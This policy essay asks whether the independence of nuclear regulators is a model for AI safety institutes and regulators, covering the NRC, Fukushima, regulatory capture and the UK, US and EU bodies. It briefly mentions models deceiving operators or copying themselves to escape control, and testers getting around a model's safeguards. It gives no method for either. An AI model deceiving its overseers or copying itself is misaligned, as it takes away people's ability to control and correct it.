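# Nuclear regulator independence as a model for AI regulators and AI safety institutes

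## What nuclear regulators and AI oversight bodies are

A nuclear safety regulator is a public body that writes the safety rules for reactors, decides who may run one, inspects the plants and can shut them down. Countries with nuclear power learned to keep this body separate from the ministries and companies that build, sell and promote reactors. Since 2023, several governments have also founded bodies to test or oversee advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. Nuclear regulation is a natural place to look for a design for them, because it also deals with a technology that few outside the industry understand and whose worst accidents could harm people who had no part in it. But nuclear regulators have legal powers that most AI bodies lack, and this affects how much independence the AI bodies need.

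### The nuclear regulator

The standard example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an agency led by five commissioners that oversees reactors, radioactive materials and spent fuel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Congress created the NRC in 1974 to take over the regulatory half of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear technology and had been criticized for this conflict of interest.

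The NRC's *How We Regulate* divides the agency's work into five parts. Staff write regulations for operators and guidance on how to meet them. They handle licences to build, run and dismantle plants. They inspect, investigate reports of wrongdoing and penalise operators who break the rules. They review incident reports daily for faults that more than one plant may share. The fifth part supports the other four and consists of the agency's own research, reviews by independent advisers, and hearings at which people affected by a decision can object.

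The Commission regulates commercial reactors mainly through licences. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as codified in the United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), nobody in the United States may possess or use a commercial reactor without one. An applicant must be equipped to meet the Commission's safety standards, and must agree to meet them and to provide any technical information the Commission thinks necessary to protect the public. The Commission may not license anyone if, in its opinion, doing so would endanger public health and safety. A licence lasts at most forty years, and the operator can apply to renew it. If an accident could release more radioactive material than the limits allow, the operator must notify the Commission immediately and can lose its licence if it doesn't.

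A nuclear reactor cannot operate until the regulator approves it, and a plant that loses its licence has to stop. The licence also requires the operator to give the regulator information, so the regulator does not have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

Only the NRC's commissioners, not its staff or the President, can issue a reactor licence, as Adam Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an essay for the *Breakthrough Journal*. The staff first evaluate the safety and environmental effects of a proposed reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of experts in engineering, materials and risk, reviews the application separately and meets in public. The commissioners then read both sets of findings and any public comments, hold a hearing, and vote. By Stein's account, they cannot withhold a licence from a reactor that meets the stated requirements.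 That is a little stronger than the wording of the Act, which lets the Commission form its own opinion about danger to the public. But this discretion is about safety and does not give the commissioners a general power to refuse a plant because they think the country has enough of them.

### The AI bodies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. The British government founded the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the functions of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and helping companies, governments, researchers and the public exchange information. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can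 do and how well its safeguards hold. The first list of things to test for included help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, harms to society such as manipulation, weak safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

In the same paper, ministers said that the Institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

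AISI therefore depends on developers' permission to see models before release. Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it access under voluntary agreements. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including flaws that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Whether or not Anthropic fixed the flaws first, the company alone decided to release the models, whereas an NRC inspector who found a comparable fault in a reactor could cite its licence.

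The British government has so far not given AISI binding functions. When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By July 2026 the government sounded slightly more open to legislation. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee that it could eventually form part of the approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In the same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, published a report that praised AISI's technical capacity but called for a separate regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement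 gap, says top research group* (2026).

The American counterpart, founded in the same month as AISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and it later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards the commercial potential of AI, though it continued to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President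 Trump's preferred term for AI. Here, CAISI refers to the body under all three names.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mission is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI can test GLM-5.2 without permission because Z.ai released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to use, but it needs the company's cooperation to test a model that exists only on an American company's servers. The framework that the White House settled in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities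 of advanced models is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other countries have mostly copied the British arrangement. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore modelled on AISI. Australia has since set up a voluntary one, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

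The EU AI Office is a different sort of body because it enforces a law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up inside one of its own departments through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

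*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a set of powers that build on each other. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Office demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Office's scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. To back up all three powers, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than 9 billion euros.

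The Office intends to use these powers sparingly. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as their first choice and reserve the formal powers for cases where talking is not sufficient. The formal powers do not include licensing. A company must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it needs no approval before release and may sell the model in Europe until the regulator objects. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, must approve a reactor before it can run.

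It helps to reserve the word "regulator" for a body that can change what a company may lawfully do, such as the NRC or the AI Office. AISI and CAISI are testing institutes, which can inform governments, companies and the public about a model but must leave any further action to others.

### Independence and capture

Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to make safety decisions without direction from the regulated industry or from officials who promote it. A body can be strongly independent of the companies it oversees but only weakly independent of government, including presidents, ministers and legislators, or the reverse. For example, a testing unit might take no money from AI companies but still soften a finding because a minister wants a launch to go smoothly. An agency that ministers cannot influence might still rely on the companies for everything it knows.

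Stein argues that the American debate confuses independence from industry with independence from politics. He thinks the NRC has stayed independent of the nuclear industry but has never been wholly independent of politics. The President appoints the five commissioners and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. White House offices review the agency's budget and, more recently, its rules, and Congress can pass laws to reverse its policies. Stein accepts this because he thinks elected officials should have some check on an agency. But he thinks the design must prevent companies, presidents and congressional offices from pressuring the agency to approve a project before the safety work is complete or despite its findings.

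A body's legal status is also a poor guide, on its own, to its independence. Formal independence is what a statute grants, while actual independence shows in how officials make decisions. The NRC's staff and its reactor safeguards committee are both formally free to reach their own conclusions. Yet Stein recalls that in 2011 four commissioners complained to the White House that the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating both groups into following orders. More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions, so the evidence is thin. But an informal arrangement of this kind would not appear on any organisation chart.

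Regulatory capture is what happens when independence from industry fails: a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes material, informational and cultural forms. Splitting the material form into money and jobs gives four routes, and most of these examples come from outside nuclear power and AI:

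- Money: drug companies' fees pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug review, and approvals have become faster while safety withdrawals after approval have increased.
- Jobs: a former Verizon lawyer led the Federal Communications Commission when it repealed the net neutrality rules that internet providers had lobbied against.
- Information: the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work, and missed critical safety faults in the 737 MAX.
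- Shared outlook: an EU expert group on AI ethics with four ethicists among its 52 members dropped its proposed "red lines" in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

These cases have other possible explanations. The communications commissioners who voted for repeal may have believed that the rules were bad policy, and faster drug approval also helps patients. But the cases do show that capture can happen without bribery. Von Knebel thinks the informational route to capture is especially dangerous in technical fields, and AI is an extreme case because most of the people who understand the leading models work for the companies that make them. The brief also borrows a distinction from scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss between weak capture, where regulation does less good than it could, and strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation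 at all. A testing institute could do harm of the strong kind if its name on a report reassured people about a model it had not been able to examine properly.

### The levers

A lever is one design feature meant to protect independence. Seven of them matter for the AI bodies:

- Location: whether the body answers to a ministry that also promotes the industry.
- Tenure: whether its head serves a fixed term, and who can dismiss that person.
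- Funding: who pays, and whether the payer can cut the money after an unwelcome finding.
- Public experts: official bodies of independent specialists who do or check the technical work.
- Private auditors: firms that assess developers, with a government licence or accreditation.
- Staffing rules: limits on shareholdings, on work that touches a former employer, and on leaving for a company one has overseen.
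- Open records: publication of the evidence and reasons behind a decision, so that outsiders can check it.

Each lever costs money, slows decisions or makes it harder to hire talented people. These drawbacks are fairly easy to justify for the NRC. Its refusal can block an entire plant, so companies and their political allies have strong reason to pressure the people who decide. AISI and CAISI have no power to refuse anything, so one could argue that they need much less protection, and even that too much distance from developers would hurt them, because they see unreleased models only if developers agree to show them.

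On the other hand, a testing institute produces only findings. Critics of CAISI's reported new arrangement told the Associated Press that its findings might be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. If that happened, no rejected application or hearing would reveal it. Others also act on the findings. Narayan told the UK Parliament that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help Ofcom apply its powers earlier in a model's life. A distorted finding can therefore lead another body to make a bad regulatory decision. These risks raise the question of whether a body that only measures needs the protection given to a body that licenses.

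## What independence did for nuclear safety, and what it cost

The argument for giving AI bodies the protections of a nuclear regulator has four premises:

1. Independence made nuclear power safer.
2. Particular levers, such as fixed terms and secure funding, produced that independence.
3. The bodies that oversee AI face the same pressures that nuclear regulators faced.
4. Governments can build the levers for AI bodies, and the levers would work there.

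The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, AI companies might pressure testers exactly as reactor builders once pressured regulators, but a government would have no reason to copy the nuclear design if independence never did much for reactor safety. Three episodes help show whether independence made reactors safer: the American split of 1974, Japan before and after the Fukushima accident, and the weakening of the NRC since 2025.

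### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, a conflict of interest. It set the goal of using atomic energy for peaceful purposes as widely as defence and public safety allowed, so the commissioners who wanted reactors built also decided when a reactor was safe enough.

Stein recounts that the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the NRC and moved development and promotion to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The law professor Jud Mathews, in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), reads this as a deliberate choice by Congress to leave promotion with the President and give safety standards and licensing to a separate commission, because politics and industry pressure had interfered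 with that safety work.

It is hard to tell from the American record whether the split made reactors safer. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer and critic of the NRC, points out that the plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and have harmed no member of the public. Their safety record is weak evidence against the split, because they have spent most of their lives under NRC supervision. The most serious accident at an American power plant, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, is also weak evidence against it, because the NRC had opened only about four years earlier and could hardly have remade the industry by then.

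The evidence that independence improved safety is also unclear. The United States has had no serious nuclear incident since 1979, and many experts credit strict regulation and an intense safety culture, according to ProPublica. But in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, says that Three Mile Island changed a great deal. After the accident, the NRC imposed new requirements and the industry founded its own oversight body. An independent regulator, a frightening accident and industry self-policing all came within about five years, and each may have contributed to the good safety record that followed.

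### Japan before and after Fukushima

The evidence from Japan is stronger. Before 2011 its reactor regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear energy. At least on paper, a Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, outside the ministry, oversaw NISA and set safety policy, according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*.

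In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the utility TEPCO. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a ten-member commission to find out why. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, made nine trips to nuclear plants, and surveyed plant workers and displaced residents. It published its findings in 2012 as *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, before the accident amounted to regulatory capture.

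ProPublica reports that investigators found this closeness allowed thin safety assessments and projections that overlooked what a major tsunami could do. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant said that TEPCO's engineers had known a 16-metre tsunami could hit the plant, and that the regulator had not acted. The speaker is anonymous and was not part of the Japanese inquiry. But if the account is right, the regulator had the power to make TEPCO deal with a hazard its engineers knew about and didn't use it, which is the kind of failure that independence should prevent.

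In Scientific American's *Killing a Nuclear Watchdog's Independence Threatens Disaster*, Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, and two other nuclear engineers call regulatory capture the primary cause of both Fukushima and the 1986 Chernobyl accident, where Soviet authorities had left a known flaw in the control rods uncorrected. "Primary" seems too strong for Chernobyl, because the Soviet Union also lacked a free press and independent courts, and an independent nuclear regulator seems unlikely to have survived there by itself. Still, the Soviet example is useful because it shows that a regulator can be captured without a private company. By the engineers' account, the Soviet regulator served a government that put national pride ahead of safety.

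Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The founding law requires the new body to exercise its authority independently and neutrally, according to OECD NEA's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024). The government put it under the Environment Ministry and gave it the same legal basis for independence as Japan's Fair Trade Commission. *Japan gets a new nuclear safety body, now needs to write rules* reports that its 460 staff came from NISA, the old safety commission and similar bodies, so the regulator became formally independent at once but with mostly the same people.

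The new authority seems to have become independent in practice. When a prime minister called for closed plants to restart quickly, its head replied that the debate over whether to use nuclear power should not influence a regulator. This reply, which Devanney quotes as a complaint, is fairly good evidence that the authority could resist a politician. It is less clear whether independence has also made Japanese reactors safer. The authority rewrote the technical standards after the accident, as APLN's *Japan’s Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* notes, and most reactors stood idle for years. Better rules and fewer running reactors would each have reduced the risk of an accident even without an independent regulator.

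### The NRC since 2025

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recently become less independent. Geiger (2026) judges in *The transformation of the NRC* that the agency changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in the previous four decades.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14215 in February 2025, arguing that independent agencies held great power without enough accountability to the President and, through him, to voters. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires these agencies to send every significant rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing it. Where the law allows, the White House budget director may stop them from spending money on particular activities. Their staff must accept the President's and the Attorney General's reading of the law.

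Executive Order 14300 followed in May and concerns the NRC alone. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) sets a target of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and directs the agency to:

- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on any request to keep an existing one running within a year, with caps on its hourly fees to enforce the deadlines;
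- revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months;
- reconsider its radiation limits, including the rule that plants keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable";
- create a fast route for reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested, without going back over risks that those departments have already addressed;
- cut staff, though teams that license new reactors may grow.

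Trump also dismissed one of the five commissioners in June 2025. A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court allowed such dismissals at nearly all similar agencies.

*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that, under White House review, the public sees a draft rule only after the NRC and the White House office have agreed on it. The NRC told Camacho that the President decides if they cannot agree. Some former NRC officials doubt that this is lawful. One participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion argued that a majority of commissioners must still approve any final safety rule, but was unsure what would happen in a real dispute and expected that the public would never find out.

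The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, has meanwhile regained influence over safety regulation, half a century after Congress separated the two roles. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, sits on the committee steering the NRC's rewrite of its rules. ProPublica reviewed records of a 2025 meeting at which Cohen told Energy Department staff to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. The administration disputes this overall account, and an Energy Department spokesperson told ProPublica that the department is committed to the highest standards of safety.

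The rewrite is very large, with 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In July the agency proposed replacing the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for radiation doses with fixed thresholds. Earlier drafts would have cut inspectors' time on emergency preparedness by 56 percent. According to Fairley's *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, Nieh has described his goals in terms of licences issued and "shovels" in the ground, though he adds that construction should be safe and secure.

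The NRC's rule on reactor designs already approved by other departments, finished in October 2026, did not go as far as critics had feared. In 2025 the NRC's then chairman told senators that Cohen had spoken of the agency "rubber-stamping" such designs, though another person familiar with the meeting says the chairman mischaracterised the remark. Under the final rule, companies may use test data from Energy Department and military reactors, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC calls this an additional way to demonstrate safety. Much will depend on how closely its staff examine the differences.

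The NRC has fewer staff to oversee safety. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals from January 2025 to February 2026, with especially heavy losses among reactor safety teams and people with ten or more years of experience. The NRC had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. The agency had roughly 3,000 staff, and its 2027 budget request would pay for 2,606 full-time posts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*.

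Political pressure does not explain all of this. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, finds a net loss of about 500 staff over the two years to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, and describes hiring problems that go back much further. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but two years later the agency had used only one of them, to give bonuses to 18 people. AI tools may also make up for some of the loss. An NRC official said in June 2026 that they were taking months off licence reviews, as Graham reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026).

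The effect on the staff who remain may matter more than the number who left. One NRC official told ProPublica that staff now "think twice" before raising anything that the industry or the White House might dislike. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes the most plausible way for a loss of independence to reduce safety. If an engineer decides not to mention a weak valve, outsiders will find no record of an overruled concern.

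No accident has followed, but it is far too early to expect one. Mathews argues in The Regulatory Review that accidents are now more likely unless reactor companies, insurers, courts and Congress do more to compensate. He does not estimate how much more likely. A participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion saw no immediate danger but worried about problems that surface years later, after the officials responsible have left government.

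### Why accident records settle little

France looks like a good test of what independence does for nuclear safety, because its early regulator was as compromised as Japan's. In the 1970s the French nuclear safety service sat inside the Ministry of Industry, and by Devanney's account the state utility, Electricité de France, effectively set its own standards. Under this arrangement France decarbonised almost all of its electricity and harmed no member of the public. It did not complete the regulator's separation until 2006.

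But severe accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of a good regulator. If a weak regulator doubled a country's chance of a severe accident from 1 percent to 2 percent per decade, the country's chance of avoiding one over thirty years would fall only from 97 percent to 94 percent. France's record is therefore likely with either a strong or a weak regulator, even though doubling the risk would be a serious failing.

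Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because governments tend to reform regulators just after accidents, when they also tighten technical standards, retrain operators and close old plants. Accidents would probably become rarer after such a reform even if independence contributed nothing. A researcher could get more data by counting minor incidents, but a stricter regulator may find and record more of them, which would make its plants look less safe.

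For these reasons, the case that independence improves safety has to rest mostly on tracing how particular hazards went unfixed, and Japan is the best example. Japan's experience supports the fairly modest claim that a regulator is more likely to leave a known danger alone if it answers to the industry's promoters. It doesn't show how much safety a country gains by adding, say, fixed terms for the leaders of a regulator that is already outside the promoting ministry.

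### The cost of delay

Independence could reduce accidents and still do more harm than good. Trump's order of May 2025 makes this argument against the NRC. It notes that companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of the much smaller number authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for this decline, saying the agency tries to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the downsides of its caution, including pollution from the power plants that run instead.

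Devanney argues more generally that a regulator whose only job is safety has no reason to count the benefits of what it regulates or the harm done by the alternatives. Devanney once asked a group of Indonesian regulators to weigh the hazards of coal against those of nuclear power. One replied that coal's problems were no concern of a nuclear regulator, which Devanney considered an honest description of the job.

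A regulator's incentives make the problem worse by favoring delay. If it approves a reactor that later fails, everyone will know who approved it. If it spends three extra years reviewing a safe reactor, a coal plant may run for three more years, and nobody can name the people its smoke kills. Separating the regulator from the promoters of nuclear power also removes the officials most likely to complain about the delay. Devanney would prefer to leave the balance between safety and power supply to the market, through a scheme that compensates people for harm. If a public agency must do it, he wants the same agency to be responsible for both supplying the power and deciding how safe is safe enough. He thinks the United States, France and Japan were right to start with that arrangement.

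Stein wants the NRC to stay independent of industry, but some of Stein's figures seem to support Devanney's argument. The agency's internal standard gives commissioners 18 to 60 days to vote on the policies and rules staff send them. Since 2019 they have averaged 270 days and finished only 20 percent of votes on time. When only three of the five seats are filled, one commissioner can block action by declining to vote, and Stein says commissioners increasingly do this for political reasons.

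These figures are strong evidence of poor management but weaker evidence of excessive caution. They cover votes on general policy and leave out the time taken to review individual reactors. Some of the stalled proposals were also safety rules. Stein's examples include a cybersecurity rule that commissioners ignored for years after 2017 and then withdrew, and emergency preparedness rules for advanced reactors that waited more than 18 months for a vote.

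Macfarlane replies that the delays come from applicants rather than the regulator. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview, she gives three examples. The Navy sent the NRC a good application for an aircraft carrier reactor, answered questions promptly and got approval in 18 months. Kairos, a start-up, got permission to build a demonstration reactor in about two years. Oklo, another start-up, submitted a poor application and failed to answer questions properly, and the NRC rejected it after a few years. She also doubts that regulation has added much to the cost of nuclear power.

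Macfarlane ran the agency and chose the examples, so they can't show what is typical. They also cover only how long a review takes. A company might get its licence in 18 months and still spend a fortune on equipment the licence requires, which is a large part of what critics mean by overregulation. Others blame factors outside the NRC. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Camacho that cheap natural gas and a lack of finance explain why Americans stopped building reactors, and called the current policy an experiment to test the rival theory that regulation is to blame. If American construction increases sharply under the new rules, Devanney's side will have a much stronger argument.

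So far, political control has not reliably made the NRC faster. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule for fusion power in May 2025, but it was still in White House review the following February. Steve Burns, another former chair, said the review process had also made the agency less transparent. He was more positive about a plan for NRC staff to observe Energy Department projects early. He thought the real test would be whether the NRC still used its own judgment when it reviewed those designs for commercial licences.

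Japan is the hardest case for Devanney. He says the early American and French plants harmed no member of the public, but he makes no such claim for the Japanese ones. Japan built about 60 reactors under the old arrangement, in under four years each on average. The arrangement ended in an accident that made the public lose trust in the industry, and the country needed years to restart even a quarter of the reactors that had been running at the start of 2011, as a participant in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion pointed out. Devanney could answer that an overcautious new regulator prolonged the shutdown, and that may be partly true. But the shutdown began with a disaster under the old regulator, so the lost electricity is at least partly a result of the arrangement he prefers.

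His argument also conflates who can give the regulator orders with what the law tells the regulator to weigh. A legislature can choose these separately. It can instruct an independent agency to consider the harm from delay without putting the agency back under the department that promotes the industry. Congress did roughly this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a year before Trump's orders, when it told the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The overregulation objection is a good reason to write such an instruction into a regulator's mandate, but a much weaker reason to let the industry's promoters decide what is safe.

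Independent AI oversight could cause harmful delays mainly where a body has the power to block a model. AISI and CAISI lack that power, so making them more independent would not in itself keep any model off the market. A licensing body could prevent a release, and if it had to consider only danger, it would have little reason to care that a medical discovery arrived two years late.

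## Separation from ministries that promote the industry

Nearly every country with nuclear power has joined the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty adopted at a conference called by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Article 8 requires each country to have a regulator with adequate powers, skills, staff and money, and to take the steps needed to secure an "effective separation" between the regulator's work and that of any organisation "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

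The rule requires a separation of functions, so a regulator can sit inside a ministry, as Japan's present one does, provided that nobody who promotes or uses nuclear power controls its decisions. The word "utilization" extends the rule to operators, so a state electricity company that runs reactors must not control the regulator either. The rule covers only licensing bodies, because Article 2 defines a regulatory body by its legal authority to grant licences. CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office do not grant licences, so applying the rule to them requires a separate argument.

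The rule is also easy to satisfy on paper. Each government decides which steps are appropriate, reports on them to the other parties, and answers questions at meetings no more than three years apart. The discussions at these meetings are confidential, and the convention has no penalty for falling short. Japan was a party throughout the years its old regulator was part of the industry ministry.

The IAEA's general safety requirements for governments, GSR Part 1, are more demanding. A government must make its regulator effectively independent in safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose duties or interests could unduly influence it. The regulator must be free of pressure from political circumstances, economic conditions and other departments, and must not take on duties that conflict with safety. GSR Part 1 also states that no regulator is wholly separate from the rest of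 government, and that the regulator should be able to advise ministers at the highest level.

### Four questions

For an AI body, the rule comes down to four questions:

1. Who appoints the head?
2. Who sets the budget?
3. Who can overrule a finding, or hold it back?
4. Is the same official rewarded for the industry's growth?

Every public body depends on someone else for its appointments and budget. The President and the Senate choose the NRC's commissioners, and Congress votes its budget. This dependence becomes a problem when the official who holds these powers also has an industry to promote. Suppose a minister is about to announce a large data centre, and the testing institute has just found a serious flaw in a model made by the company that will build it. The minister has a reason to ask for the report to be delayed by a week, and an institute head whose job and budget depend on the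 minister has a reason to agree. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Each of the six main AI bodies has a host that also promotes or uses AI.

| Body | Host | Host's industrial role |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Commerce Department, through NIST; White House officials reportedly share control | Promotes American business and runs a programme to export American AI |
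| AISI (United Kingdom) | Cabinet Office; until July 2026, the science and technology department | Leads national AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital policy department | Funds AI research and computing centres, and encourages European firms to adopt AI |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | The ministry promotes Japanese industry, including AI and chips |
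| Korean AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Develops technology, including AI, for Korean companies |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canada's industry department; supports AI companies and computing |

In 2012, Japan's government took nuclear regulation away from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In 2024, it set up its AI safety institute in an agency under the same ministry, which now again oversees both the promotion of a technology and the people who look for its dangers. The two cases differ greatly, though, because other ministries help steer the institute and it has no power over any company.

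The EU AI Office matters most because it is the only one of the six that can fine a company or restrict a model. These powers legally belong to the Commission, which also employs the Office's head and pays for its work, so the Commission's political leaders can overrule the Office's staff. One commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible both for the department that enforces the AI Act and for making Europe more competitive in AI. This conflict of interest is probably weaker than it would be in Washington, because most of the leading models that the Office regulates come from American companies, while the Commission wants European companies to grow. It would be strongest in a case against a European developer such as France's Mistral.

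### Britain's institute moves to the centre

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government had created the department in 2023 to drive economic growth and make the country a science and technology superpower, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. The institute describes itself on its website as a "directorate" of the department, an ordinary internal division. Growth remained the department's main aim under Labour. Liz Kendall, who later headed the department, told MPs that her first priority was to use science and technology to grow the economy, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. She cited the launch of five AI growth zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

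Ministers directed AISI openly. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) explained that he had renamed the institute, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any source. He had also launched a team inside it to study criminal misuse. None of this was improper, since ministers normally decide what a government laboratory studies, and testing models from any source was a sensible instruction. But a minister could use the same power to stop the institute from studying a subject.

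The government also gave AISI a role in promoting AI. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, told Parliament that AISI works with security officials and other experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth", while also assessing its risks (Parallel Parliament). Under the IAEA's requirements, a nuclear regulator should not have such a duty.

After winning power in 2024, Labour had promised an AI bill that would instead turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. Ministers answer to Parliament for such a body and usually fund it, but they don't run it from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, supported the idea and called for operational freedom and limited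 political control. It warned that an earlier government had meant to make its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, which in the paper's judgment made the centre less effective.

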